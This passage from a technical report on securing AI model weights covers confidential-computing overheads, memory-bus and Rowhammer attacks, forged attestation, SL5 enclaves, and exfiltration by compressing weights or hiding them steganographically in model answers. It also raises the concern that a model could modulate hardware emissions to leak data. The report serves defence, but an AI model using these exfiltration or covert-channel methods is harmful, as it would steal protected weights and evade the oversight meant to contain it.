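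Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, report far larger slowdowns. They tested data parallelism, in which each GPU holds a complete copy of the model and the GPUs pass their gradients around a ring. With n GPUs, adding up one batch of gradients takes 2(n − 1) steps, and each GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another at every step. GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, sent its gradients in 142 batches per training step, so with four GPUs:

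4 × 142 × (4 − 1) = 1,704 cryptographic operations per GPU

Training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. With eight GPUs, GPT-2 XL took 81.8 times as long.

These figures don't apply to Blackwell. Lee and colleagues ran their tests before NVIDIA had released drivers for this kind of training, so they wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPU's ordinary compute cores. They checked the programs against a real H100 in confidential mode, and the results for language models differed by 1.3% on average. But that check used a single GPU, so it didn't test traffic between GPUs, which caused nearly all the slowdown. On Blackwell, confidential mode adds about 11 µs to each short message, so the 852 messages in a GPT-2 XL step would lengthen it by only about 9 milliseconds, plus the effect of the lower bandwidth.

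The finding that many small messages add more overhead than a few large ones should carry over better. Lee and colleagues raised the amount of gradient data in each batch from 44 MB to about 430 MB, which cut the number of transfers from 145 to 9. They report that training GPT-2 XL on four GPUs then took 3.03 times as long as without protection. They also report that the change made training 7.31 times faster, which would leave a slowdown of 5.7 times, so one of the figures must be wrong or use a different baseline. Protection slowed training by only 21% on two GPUs that split the weights between them, as larger models require.

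Protected PCIe, the NVIDIA mode that leaves NVLink unencrypted on Hopper, avoids this slowdown but lets anyone who can tap the links record the gradients.

### Training across many servers

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of confidential training across servers, which is how developers train every frontier model. Confidential mode blocks direct network access to GPU memory, so gradients have to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Lee and colleagues expect the CPUs' encryption to become the main bottleneck beyond eight GPUs.

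To estimate the slowdown roughly, suppose each copy of a 1.05-trillion-parameter model occupies 72 B200s, and many copies train together. Each GPU then has about 14.6 billion gradients, or 29 GB at 16 bits. If the GPUs combine gradients in a ring, each sends nearly twice that amount, about 58 GB, and receives as much. A 400-gigabit network card, a common choice for AI servers, could send this in 1.2 seconds, while the encrypted link at 10 GB a second would take 5.8. If a step took 14 seconds, as in the 41-billion-parameter test, and the GPUs had to wait for the transfer, the extra 4.6 seconds would make training a third slower. Traffic within each copy would add to the delay, because its 72 GPUs are spread across nine servers. Adding processor threads wouldn't help, since Asad and Grunseid found that each GPU's encrypted link uses only about one processor core at a time.

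Trusted I/O could restore direct access if both the GPU and the network card supported it. Larger machines would also help. Super Protocol (2026), a confidential computing vendor, lists a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs among the supported systems. Even if each GPU had only as much memory as a B200, the rack would hold 13.2 TB, just enough for the 12.6 TB of weights and optimiser values. According to the same page, customers with existing Blackwell racks must instead build and harden the host's operating system and all the software above it, which makes them responsible for a very large trusted computing base.

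### Researchers need access to the weights

Researchers need more access to a model they are training than anyone needs to an HSM's key, which nobody has to look at or try out new code on. They change their code daily, watch the error for signs of trouble, adjust settings and restart from earlier checkpoints. They also fine-tune the finished model, examine its weights, and do interpretability work, trying to explain its behaviour from its internal calculations.

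Attestation works poorly during training because it records the software present at startup, and researchers keep adding code afterwards. Confidential mode also hinders them by limiting profiling.

Bing, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *INTCC*, propose splitting the researcher's environment in two. The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch code in a controller that nobody else has to trust. The data stays in a separate, attested runtime that carries out the operations, and the controller has only small stand-in objects that refer to the data, much like the handles an HSM gives to software. The runtime tracks which results depend on secret data and releases only those the owner's policy allows. It can also prove to an auditor that the work followed the policy without revealing the researcher's code. Bing and colleagues report a slowdown of less than 5% when fine-tuning a language model.

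They designed the system to protect a data owner from the people processing the data, but a developer could try the same split to protect weights from its own staff. How well this worked would depend on what the policy let the runtime release. If the runtime released only the error, as one 32-bit number every 14 seconds, it would send out about 25 kB a day, and sending out 1.05 TB would take more than 100,000 years. The weights could leak faster if researchers could ask for statistics on any part of them. RAND's warning about custom loss functions also applies.

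### The SL5 Standard's rules on code

Thiergart and colleagues take a stricter approach. They put every system with direct access to protected weights in a weight enclave, an isolated network zone in one facility. Training, fine-tuning and interpretability work all happen there. The enclave runs only code that the developer has tested and signed, and they prohibit interactive coding inside it. Sensitive operations on the weights need approval from two people, at least one of them a custodian with the highest level of vetting.

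Researchers can still experiment quickly outside the enclave, on the wider isolated network, where lower-risk models can run. Code written by protected models also runs there, in confined environments. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that a protected model could send out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models would then carry out.

This should work well for ideas that researchers can test on a small model. It is less suitable for problems that appear only at full scale, because every diagnostic program would need testing and signing while an expensive training run was paused. Developers could reduce the delay by approving a flexible set of diagnostic tools in advance, but an attacker could combine more flexible tools in more ways.

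The limit on data leaving the enclave is also a problem for interpretability work, because it relies on the weights being much larger than the outputs that need to leave. Suppose a model has 60 layers and a researcher saves 8,000 two-byte numbers per layer for each token. That is 960 kB per token, so about 1.1 million tokens would produce as much data as Large 4's weights. The analysis would therefore have to run inside the enclave on signed code, and only small summaries could leave.

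Accelerators could check inference workloads by verifying the sequence of tasks or allowing only a few fused kernels. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether the same methods would work for training, fine-tuning and interpretability. Checking training that follows a fixed recipe looks feasible, because its steps repeat with few changes. Checking interpretability work looks much harder, because researchers often don't know what calculation they need until they see the previous result.

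### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Usually one group of machines generates the attempts while another updates the weights and repeatedly sends them to the first. Sealing therefore has to cover both groups and the transfers between them.

Loading Large 4 into a server's eight B200s takes about 13 to 38 seconds over their encrypted links, by the estimates given earlier for inference. The server has no room for a second copy, so it must stop generating while it loads the new one. If updates came every ten minutes, loading would take 2% to 6% of the server's time. At one update a minute, it would take 22% to 63%, and the developer would have to update less often or send only part of the weights.

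The number of transfers also affects security. A hundred servers updated every ten minutes would together receive 14,400 copies a day, and each server would have to prove its identity before it got the key. HSM owners also copy keys between devices in encrypted form, but far less often.

The task software changes constantly, but it never needs the weights, so it can stay outside the sealed area and exchange only text with the model. Thiergart and colleagues require all transfers above the enclave's outbound limit to go on encrypted physical media, so machines that share weights this often need to be in the same enclave. Their one example of training across sites, which they call speculative, has staff carry gradients between facilities once a day.

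### Three places to draw the boundary

A developer could start sealing the weights at different points, and each choice leaves something exposed.

| Choice | What stays exposed | Cost during training |
|---|---|---|
| Seal only after training | Weights, gradients and checkpoints throughout the run | None |
| Seal training and the finished model | Training methods, and whatever the approved code outputs | 10% to 13% on one server, unknown across servers, and slower research |
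| Seal the finished model and guard checkpoints by other means | Weights and gradients in the training machines' memory | Network isolation, key management and approval procedures |

Sealing weights only after training still protects them where they are hardest to control, such as on rented servers or at a customer's site. But readable copies may remain elsewhere, as with a key imported into an HSM, and a months-long training run leaves many opportunities to make them.

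Sealing both phases comes closest to the HSM design, but it doesn't protect the knowledge of how to train the model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that developers can centralise weights on secured servers, while training methods are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. From 2012 to 2023, better methods roughly halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance every eight months. A thief with a year's worth of these methods could therefore need only about a third as much computing to train a comparable model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting methods against the strongest attackers would restrict daily work more than protecting weights does.

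The last option leaves the weights readable in the training cluster's memory and relies on the controls around the cluster. The developer encrypts every checkpoint, requires two people to approve its release, runs only signed code on machines that hold the weights, and limits how much data can leave the cluster. Someone who gets malicious code onto a training machine can still read the weights there but has trouble getting them out. The SL5 Standard calls for both these controls and accelerators that protect themselves, so it combines this option with sealed training.

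With the hardware on sale in late 2026, a frontier developer's best choice is probably to guard the checkpoints during training and seal only the finished model, because nobody has shown how much sealing slows training across thousands of chips. A company that fine-tunes a model on a single server can already seal the weights both during and after training, with a slowdown of about 10% to 13%, and its training code probably changes little enough to sign.

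## Physical attacks, side channels and the vendors who must be trusted

Sealing a finished model moves the risk to the machine that serves it. The people who install, repair and guard that machine have physical access to it, as does anyone who steals it. HSM designers plan for a thief who takes the device away and opens it, while the designers of server processors and accelerators plan for much weaker physical attacks.

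### An HSM and an accelerator in the wrong hands

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that a GPU's confidential mode controls only which code may read the weights in HBM and leaves them unencrypted.

The chip's package gives some protection. HBM has no sockets, and each stack is joined to the GPU by more than a thousand data connections, far too fine to reach by hand. Gu and colleagues expect that opening the package to probe them would probably destroy the chip. But the chip would not detect the attempt or respond to it, and an attacker can buy GPUs of the same model to practise on.

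| | HSM with tamper response | Data-centre GPU in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Where the secret sits | Small memory inside a tamper mesh | HBM inside the chip package, unencrypted |
| Obstacle to probing | Mesh and sensors | Dense wiring that breaks easily |
| Reaction to probing | Erases the key | None |
| After someone unplugs it | A battery keeps the key and the sensors going | The weights fade from the HBM |
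| After someone restarts it elsewhere | The thief still needs the owner's login | The machine can pass attestation and ask for the weights again |

The GPU does better than the HSM in one respect, because a thief who steals an unplugged server gets no weights with it. The last row is more worrying, because a stolen server is still genuine and so is its attestation. If the key service checks only the chip type and software, it will send the stolen server the key to the weights, and the thief can then attack the running machine for as long as necessary.

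### What the manufacturers exclude

Intel and AMD, like NVIDIA, leave physical probing out of their threat models. Intel says the memory encryption on its servers gives limited confidentiality against someone with physical access, and no protection against altered or replayed data. AMD places physical attacks outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

These exclusions are reasonable if the data centre's operator is trustworthy, as the manufacturers assume. But *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) points out that many customers use TEEs precisely to avoid trusting the operator. A developer renting servers for its weights is often in that position. For SL4, RAND requires the TEE to resist physical attack, so none of the three manufacturers' current products qualifies.

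### Attacks on the memory bus

A confidential virtual machine's encrypted memory sits in ordinary modules plugged into the server's motherboard. In 2025, two groups of researchers showed that this encryption gives little protection against someone who can put an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its slot.

The weakness is that the encryption is deterministic. As long as the encryption key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore see when a value recurs without decrypting anything, and a program may read different values depending on the digits of a secret key. Chuang and colleagues used those patterns to recover an entire secret key from a single signing operation.

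Georgia Tech and Purdue researchers first used this method in WireTap, an attack on SGX, Intel's older TEE for individual programs. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment can be bought second-hand for under $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the attestation key takes 45 minutes. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirects memory addresses instead of just watching the traffic. TEE.fail extended WireTap's approach to the newer DDR5 memory and to TDX, which protected the virtual machine in the eight-B200 benchmark.

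| Attack | Systems | Access | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 memory | Physical access to the server | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Brief access to the motherboard | Under €50 | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory, and a breach of SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys from fully updated machines, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

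Earlier work estimated that such equipment cost about $170,000, which let sellers of TEE services dismiss the attacks as laboratory exercises. Chuang and colleagues built their equipment with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. KU Leuven says Battering RAM leaves no trace, and that attackers could gain access through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance.

Neither Intel nor AMD has repaired the underlying problem, and Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the encryption on existing processors with an update. Intel declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, for WireTap and Battering RAM. It recommends an integrity mode on its newer server processors against attacks that redirect addresses, but that mode should not stop TEE.fail, which only reads the bus. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon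 6 as affected and keeps physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations.

Intel's earlier SGX for PCs was stronger here because it encrypted the same data differently at every write, but it protected at most 512 MB. Intel gave up that property to cover a terabyte on servers, which made the TEE large enough to hold a model but also easier to attack. *TEE Anchor* (2026) treats a robust hardware fix as unrealistic for now, partly because the stronger encryption was slow.

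Battering RAM defeats the firmware defences that manufacturers added after BadRAM, a related attack from 2024, according to the announcement of TU Graz's talk *Past the Perimeter* (2026). In *DisARMed*, Henes, Bowden and colleagues (2026) used redirected memory addresses to attack Arm processors. Starting from an ordinary program without kernel access, they broke into both the Linux kernel and TrustZone, Arm's long-established TEE.

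The most troubling successor to these attacks uses software alone, with no interposer. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the secret seed behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan, a server processor introduced in 2021. They ran their own code on the processor's security controller, then read the seed from its fuses. Locking the server room doesn't prevent this. AMD derives each attestation key from such a seed and the firmware's version numbers, so someone with the seed can produce the key for a fully patched machine while running unpatched firmware.

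### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a leaked memory

Watching a memory bus is a poor way to read weights because the processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks. At one byte per weight, an observer would have to guess 16 weights at once, from up to 2¹²⁸ combinations, to recognise a block. Battering RAM avoids the guessing by accessing protected memory directly, but if the virtual machine erases its copy after the model loads, the weights are in the processor's memory only during loading.

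The attestation key is a much better target because it's tiny and gives access to everything else. Someone who steals it can write a report describing a fully protected machine, sign it, and send it to the key service from an ordinary computer. The report passes the service's checks, so the service releases the key to the weights. The thief then needs only the encrypted file, and nobody has had to touch the developer's own servers.

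The WireTap researchers said the stolen key lets an attacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware" (The Hacker News, 2025). Reading one machine's memory exposes whatever that machine was running, but a fake machine can keep requesting every model whose key service accepts processors of that type until the manufacturer revokes the key. Somebody must notice the theft before that happens, and the processors that Chuang and colleagues attacked had Intel's best rating, "UpToDate".

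Chuang and colleagues extended this attack to NVIDIA's confidential mode. They presented an attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and ran AI software with no TEE protection while passing the checks. They did not need to break the GPU, because its report shows only that a genuine GPU exists somewhere, and a forged processor report can make any computer appear to contain it. A key service that checks both reports, as Fortanix's does, is therefore still vulnerable if it relies on the processor's report to link them.

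A design in which only the accelerator can decrypt the weights, such as Ascend-CC, would protect them even if an attacker stole a processor key, which is a strong reason to prefer it. It would still depend on the accelerator's own attestation key. Nobody has published the extraction of such a key from an NVIDIA data-centre GPU.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

An attacker with no physical access can sometimes corrupt memory using software alone. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads some rows of memory so rapidly that electrical charge leaks from neighbouring rows and flips bits there. The first such attack on NVIDIA GPUs, in 2025, only damaged models' accuracy.

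*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can steal model weights by flipping bits in GPU memory. A GPU keeps its page tables, which record which parts of memory each program may use, in the same memory as the programs' data. By flipping a bit in a page table, an ordinary program on an RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, gained access to all of the GPU's memory. The program then read cryptographic keys and the weights of a language model that another program was serving. It could scan the card's roughly 47 GB of user memory in under five minutes.

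The attack worked only with error-correcting memory (ECC) switched off, which was the default on such cards at two cloud providers. ECC on these GPUs corrects one flipped bit in a 16-byte group and detects two, but three can go undetected. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on the A6000, compared with 16 in the 2025 attack. With ECC on, they gained full control of the server after four days of preparation and an attack that took less than two minutes.

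According to OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, NVIDIA has responded by recommending that users keep ECC on, restrict the GPU's access to the host's memory, and use data-centre GPUs where security matters. NVIDIA no longer treats ECC alone as a complete defence.

None of these attacks has been demonstrated on the hardware that serves frontier models. Lin and colleagues saw no flipped bits on the HBM GPUs they tested, and it is unknown how confidential mode affects the attacks. In confidential mode, Blackwell customers also give each virtual machine its own GPUs, so an attacker who can run programs on them has usually already broken into the virtual machine and has easier ways to take the weights. Rowhammer would matter more for a stricter device that let outsiders run programs but kept the weights from them, because the flipped bits bypass the device's access rules. Accepting only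 approved kernels, a proposed defense against composition attacks, should also block most hammering programs.

### Listening to the chip

A chip's power draw and electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it handles. Someone who records the emissions while the chip processes known inputs can test guesses about a weight, because the right guess predicts the variations better than the wrong ones. HSM makers have to defend against the same kind of attack on keys.

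The best-known demonstrations used small devices. BarraCUDA, by a team that included Lejla Batina and Yuval Yarom, recovered weights of image-recognition networks from the electromagnetic emissions of NVIDIA's Jetson Nano, a hobbyist board with 4 GB of memory. TPUXtract, from North Carolina State University, recovered the structure of a network, such as the type and size of each layer, with over 99% accuracy from Google's Edge TPU, a low-power chip for cameras and sensors. It did not recover the weights, although news reports often described it as stealing a whole model.

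At one byte per weight, the Jetson's memory could hold at most 4 billion weights, and Large 4 has more than 250 times as many. The experiments used networks far below that limit, typically with millions of weights. No one has published the recovery of a large language model's weights from a data-centre accelerator in this way.

In a side-channel attack, separating the signals is probably harder than testing all the weights. One recording of the model at work covers every weight it used, and testing 256 possible values for each of 1.05 trillion one-byte weights takes about 270 trillion guesses. Even if each guess had to be compared with 10,000 recordings, a few GPUs could do the arithmetic in hours. But an accelerator does thousands of multiplications at once, often for many users, and their emissions overlap. Whether a well-funded laboratory could separate them is unknown, and the absence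 of a published attack is weak evidence about what a state can do.

The accelerator's own keys are a more immediate worry. Its attestation key is only a few dozen bytes long and signs a fresh report on request, so an attacker who has the machine can collect as many side-channel recordings as needed to recover it. A designer with a limited budget for shielding should spend it on the circuits that handle keys.

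### Shuffling the weights in memory

CloakLM is designed to make stolen HBM contents useless without encrypting them. Serving software normally stores each layer's weights in long unbroken stretches of memory, in the order the model uses them, so someone with a raw copy can work out which numbers belong where. Jain and colleagues added about 300 lines of code to PyTorch and vLLM that load the layers in random order, scatter the weights over randomly chosen 2 MB pages, and fill the link between the processor and the GPU with dummy traffic to slow down anyone copying data through it.

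The GPU still finds everything through its page tables, so the model runs as before. Scattering the pages took 1.5 to 3 seconds, and Jain and colleagues measured no slowdown in inference when they scattered them only at startup or very rarely afterwards. The dummy traffic added 9 seconds to loading an 8-billion-parameter model and 36 seconds to loading a 30-billion-parameter one. At the same rate, it would add about 20 minutes for Large 4, unless loading several GPUs at once shortened the delay.

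In CloakLM's test, an attacker who had a copy of the memory, knew the model's architecture and had one correct answer to check against could rebuild up to 11 GB of an unprotected model in eight hours. With CloakLM, the same attacker failed at 64 MB, which fills 32 pages that can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders. The dummy traffic also increased the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to over 8 minutes. At that speed, copying the 131 GB on any one of the eight GPUs serving Large 4 would take about 22 minutes.

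The experiments used L40S cards, which have GDDR6 memory instead of HBM, and no model larger than 30 billion parameters. Jain and colleagues simulated tapping the link in software, and in that test they rebuilt only a small image classifier. They describe their aim as "cost imposition, not secrecy".

An attacker could avoid trying the pages in every order if the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one. Each 2 MB page holds about a million 16-bit weights, and comparing them with the public model should show where the page belongs, much as ArrowMatch undid shuffled columns. The page tables are a more serious weakness. Jain and colleagues assume that the attacker can't read them, but the Rowhammer work showed that NVIDIA's GPUs keep them in GPU memory, so a complete copy of the HBM would probably include the record of where every page went. The attacker would still have to work out the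 random layer order, but the number of layers is limited and their contents can help to identify them.

CloakLM also relies on a trusted host, which confidential mode does not. The two could be combined, with confidential mode keeping the host out and CloakLM's shuffling delaying someone who probes the HBM. The dummy traffic would then not be worth adding, because confidential mode already encrypts the link, which is its main bottleneck. The shuffling adds so little overhead that it's worth including, but it would only delay an unprepared thief, whereas an HSM erases its keys when it detects tampering.

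### Who has to be trusted

Even with perfect physical protection, the developer would depend on every company that made or runs the hardware. A failure or betrayal by any one of the parties below could expose the weights.

| Party | What it could do | What a developer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designer, such as NVIDIA, Intel or AMD | Leave a flaw or a hidden way to read protected memory | Very little, because the designs are secret |
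| Firmware signer, usually the designer | Sign firmware that releases the weights | The firmware's fingerprint, but usually not its source code |
| Foundry that makes the chip | Alter the circuits, or copy secrets written at the factory | Samples, by destroying them |
| Attestation service | Vouch for a false chip, or fail to revoke a stolen key | A list of chips that the developer keeps itself |
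| Cloud operator | Attach an interposer, or let someone else do so | Little beyond contracts and audits |

HSM buyers also trust a manufacturer that designs the device and signs its firmware. But they can install the HSM in their own building, independent laboratories evaluate it, and it needs no outside service to verify it each time it starts. Users of a confidential GPU usually have to trust the CPU's manufacturer as well as the GPU's.

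An HSM's owner can check from a key's flags that the device generated the key itself, but a GPU's buyer can't verify that the factory kept no copy of the GPU's identity key. Attackers exploited a similar dependence on a vendor in 2011, when they stole data about SecurID login tokens from the tokens' maker, RSA. RSA later confirmed that they had used the data in an attack on the defence company Lockheed Martin.

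### What a state could compel or infiltrate

A government can try to force a manufacturer to sign weaker software. In 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write iPhone software that would let the FBI guess a passcode without the usual limits. Apple contested the order, and the FBI dropped the case after getting into the phone another way, so the courts never decided whether Apple had to comply. A similar order to a GPU maker could demand signed firmware that copies out protected memory.

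A developer can defend itself fairly well against malicious firmware by having its key service refuse every version it hasn't approved. Its defence is much weaker if the manufacturer is ordered to certify a false chip, because anyone who controls the manufacturer's certificates can create a software-only machine that reports whatever fingerprints the key service requires.

Infiltration is harder to detect than compulsion. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, for more than two decades from 1970. The agencies sold governments machines whose messages they could read. The machines were tamper-resistant and came from a neutral country, but the buyers had no way to see the flaw in the design. An accelerator is far more complicated than a cipher machine, so a hidden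 weakness would probably be easier to place and harder to find.

How much this matters depends on which state the developer fears. NVIDIA, Intel and AMD are all American companies, so a European developer such as Mistral can't be very confident that their TEEs would protect a closed model from the US government. An American developer has less reason to worry about compulsion at home and more reason to worry about a spy at a supplier, a foundry abroad or a hosting company. The help from national security agencies that RAND expected at SL5 could improve the inspection of chips and suppliers, but the developer would then have to trust those agencies too.

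### How far guards make up for weak chips

Bus attacks need somebody to open the server and attach hardware, and TEE.fail also needs control of the server's operating system. Locked racks, cameras, seals and a rule that nobody works on a machine alone would make that much harder. A developer with its own building can probably make up for most of the weakness of current memory encryption with physical security. Those measures can't stop an extraction that runs entirely in software, as on EPYC Milan, or protect against a flaw that was already in the chip when it was delivered.

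Guarding the developer's own machines also achieves little if the key service accepts any genuine processor. An attacker can buy a second-hand server of the right model, extract its attestation key off-site, and use it to request the weights.

The remedy is for the key service to accept only machines that the developer knows are in a guarded place. Chuang and colleagues suggest a list of approved processors, and report that several blockchain projects are adopting either such lists or checks on a machine's location. Intel recommends that owners identify their machines by the platform certificates they hold. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation endorse the machines it controls. With such a list, a key stolen from an unlisted server is useless, so an attacker has to get at one of the listed machines.

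A developer that owns its servers can build the list itself by recording each processor and GPU on delivery and deleting the entry for any that leaves the building for repair. A developer that rents capacity needs the cloud operator to say which machines are in which data centre and who has access to them. Confidential computing was supposed to remove the need to trust the operator on this, although an operator that only has to keep its buildings secure needs less trust than one that could read the weights at will.

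## Sealing the room instead of the chip

A developer that has to guard its servers anyway can treat the whole room as the sealed device. The weights are then readable inside ordinary accelerators, and walls, guards and a narrow network connection replace the HSM's case. Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard, published in March 2026, is the most detailed plan of this kind. Thiergart and colleagues designed it to stop an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They wrote it mainly for a developer that is close to automating its own research and whose best model is worth more used internally than released as a public product.

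### Inside a weight enclave

The weight enclaves described earlier are each confined to one building and sit inside a larger network with no outside connection. That network can link several buildings, but no network cable joins two enclaves.

Everyone who uses the network, including a researcher in San Francisco, must work in a room built like those where US agencies handle secret intelligence. Its walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken shell, usually without windows. Wireless devices are banned, and people enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from following them in. Two people with the highest level of vetting must always be present, and one of them must escort anyone with a lower level, including the chip manufacturer's repair engineers.

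Machines that process protected models also sit in shielded racks, which must cut the power of radio signals by 100 decibels, or ten-billion-fold. The shielding is partly meant to stop outsiders from eavesdropping. Thiergart and colleagues also worry that an advanced model could deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send messages out.

The plan is demanding, and nobody claims to have carried it out. According to the SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at AI companies doesn't reach SL5. In her conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said it would be extremely hard to get engineers to move to remote data centres. Allowing secure offices on the isolated network avoids that problem. She also asked whether a developer could offer inference at all at SL5. For now, the draft limits inference to internal use, because nothing on the isolated network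 may be publicly accessible.

### A limit on outgoing data

The enclave's narrow exit is a hardware device that caps how fast data can leave. It still works if an intruder controls every computer inside and nobody notices. Thiergart and colleagues don't set a figure, because the right one depends on the model's size and the attacker, but the calculation is simple. At 100 kB a second, Large 4's 1.05 TB would take:

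1,050,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 100,000 bytes per second = 10,500,000 seconds, or about 122 days

At 10 kB a second, copying the weights would take about 3.3 years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. The copy would also still be on the isolated network, so the thief would need another way to get it out.

The cap also limits legitimate use. A token of English text is about 4 bytes, so 100 kB a second allows 25,000 tokens a second, about as much as four of the MiniMax servers described earlier produce. That could be enough for a research group, especially if the enclave sends out only the model's final answers and not its intermediate reasoning, as Thiergart and colleagues suggest. It is far too little for a large public service. A service that sends out a million tokens a second would need a cap of at least 4 MB a second, which would let a thief take 1.05 TB in about three days.

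A developer that keeps the same weights in several enclaves also needs to cap the enclaves' combined output rate. If ten enclaves can each send 100 kB a second, an intruder in all ten could take a different tenth of the weights from each and have the full set in 12 days.

The cap does not protect small secrets. A 32-byte key crosses a 100 kB/s link in a third of a millisecond, and if an encrypted copy of the weights exists outside the enclave, a thief who obtains that copy needs only the key to read it. The standard creates such copies because it requires transfers too large for the cap to travel on encrypted physical media. The keys for those disks therefore need to be kept in a real HSM that has no function for exporting them in readable form.

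### Compressing the weights, and the answers

The cap depends on the weights being much larger than the outputs that need to leave, an assumption Thiergart and colleagues state. If the assumption is false, the developer needs other controls. A thief can reduce the size difference by compressing the weights first.

Compression for everyday use has to leave a model that runs quickly, but a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) tested how much further this allows weights to be compressed. They split each layer's weights into small groups, replaced each group with the nearest entry in a short codebook, and repeated the process on the remaining error. They then repaired the model by training it further on a small amount of text.

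Researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. After repair training on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the original training data, the model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% before compression. Random weights given the same repair training scored 25.6%, about what guessing would give, so the knowledge came from the compressed weights.

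The evidence for larger models is weaker. A 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when it was compressed to about 1.5 bits per weight, though it had only a twentieth as much repair training. Brown and colleagues suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model could shrink to 0.1 bits per weight, but they measured only how closely the weights matched the originals, not whether the model still worked. The table applies these ratios to Large 4, along with the two compressed versions that anyone can download.

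| Version of Large 4 | Size | Time to leave at 100 kB/s | Time to leave at 10 kB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per weight | 1,050 GB | 122 days | 3.3 years |
| Four-bit version | 610 GB | 71 days | 1.9 years |
| Unsloth's one-bit version | 233 GB | 27 days | 9 months |
| 1.15 bits per weight, as in the 1.5-billion-parameter test | 151 GB | 17 days | 6 months |
| 0.1 bits per weight, unproven | 13 GB | 1.5 days | 15 days |

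A developer should therefore set the cap based on the smallest useful copy of the model. On present evidence, that copy is probably between 150 and 250 GB for a model like Large 4, so a cap of 100 kB a second seems too high and 10 kB a second seems reasonable. Brown and colleagues also tried training a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress.

The developer can also use compression to fit more legitimate output under a tight cap. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite its answers more concisely, then encoded the text using another model's predictions of each next word. This reduced the answers to about 3% of their original size. At that ratio, 100 kB a second would carry the equivalent of about 830,000 tokens a second, close to the public service's one million. But users would get shortened answers,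 and a model outside the enclave would have to decode each one.

They also tried a more extreme method, in which a small model outside asks yes-or-no questions and the large model inside answers each with one bit. On easier tests, ten such answers let the small model solve 23% to 72% of the problems that it had failed and the large model had solved. But when the small model answered its own questions, it still solved 19% to 67%, and on two of the eight tests it did better than with the large model's answers. Most of the gain came from giving the small model another attempt, so the method can't yet replace sending full answers.

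### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

An intruder who controls the inference server can hide data in text that looks normal. If "begins" and "starts" are equally good next words, choosing "begins" can stand for 0 and "starts" for 1. An accomplice with an ordinary customer account then reads the bits from the answers.

Brown and colleagues estimated how long it would take to steal the weights of a model with 1.8 trillion parameters by hiding them in its output. They assumed 200,000 fake accounts, each receiving ten pages of text a day, with a tenth of the data available for hiding weights. Stealing the uncompressed weights would take about 6,000 days, while stealing a copy compressed to half a bit per weight would take 188. If the developer has a 0.1% chance of noticing each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing from 0.2% to 83%. The 0.1% figure is a guess, and it ignores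 the possibility that a thief who takes more data each day is easier to spot.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a check based on how models choose each token. The model gives every possible next token a score. The serving software adds a random number, generated from a seed, to each score and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can therefore repeat the calculation and see which token the server should have picked.

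1. A gateway outside the inference server logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate, trusted server picks a random sample of answers and recomputes them.
3. Security staff investigate answers whose tokens differ too much from the recomputed ones.

Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the trusted server can process the whole text in one pass. The server also needs to check only a small sample of answers. If a service sends 1 TB of text a day in 2 kB messages and 1% of them carry hidden data, checking 100,000 of the 500 million daily messages should catch about 1,000 that carry it.

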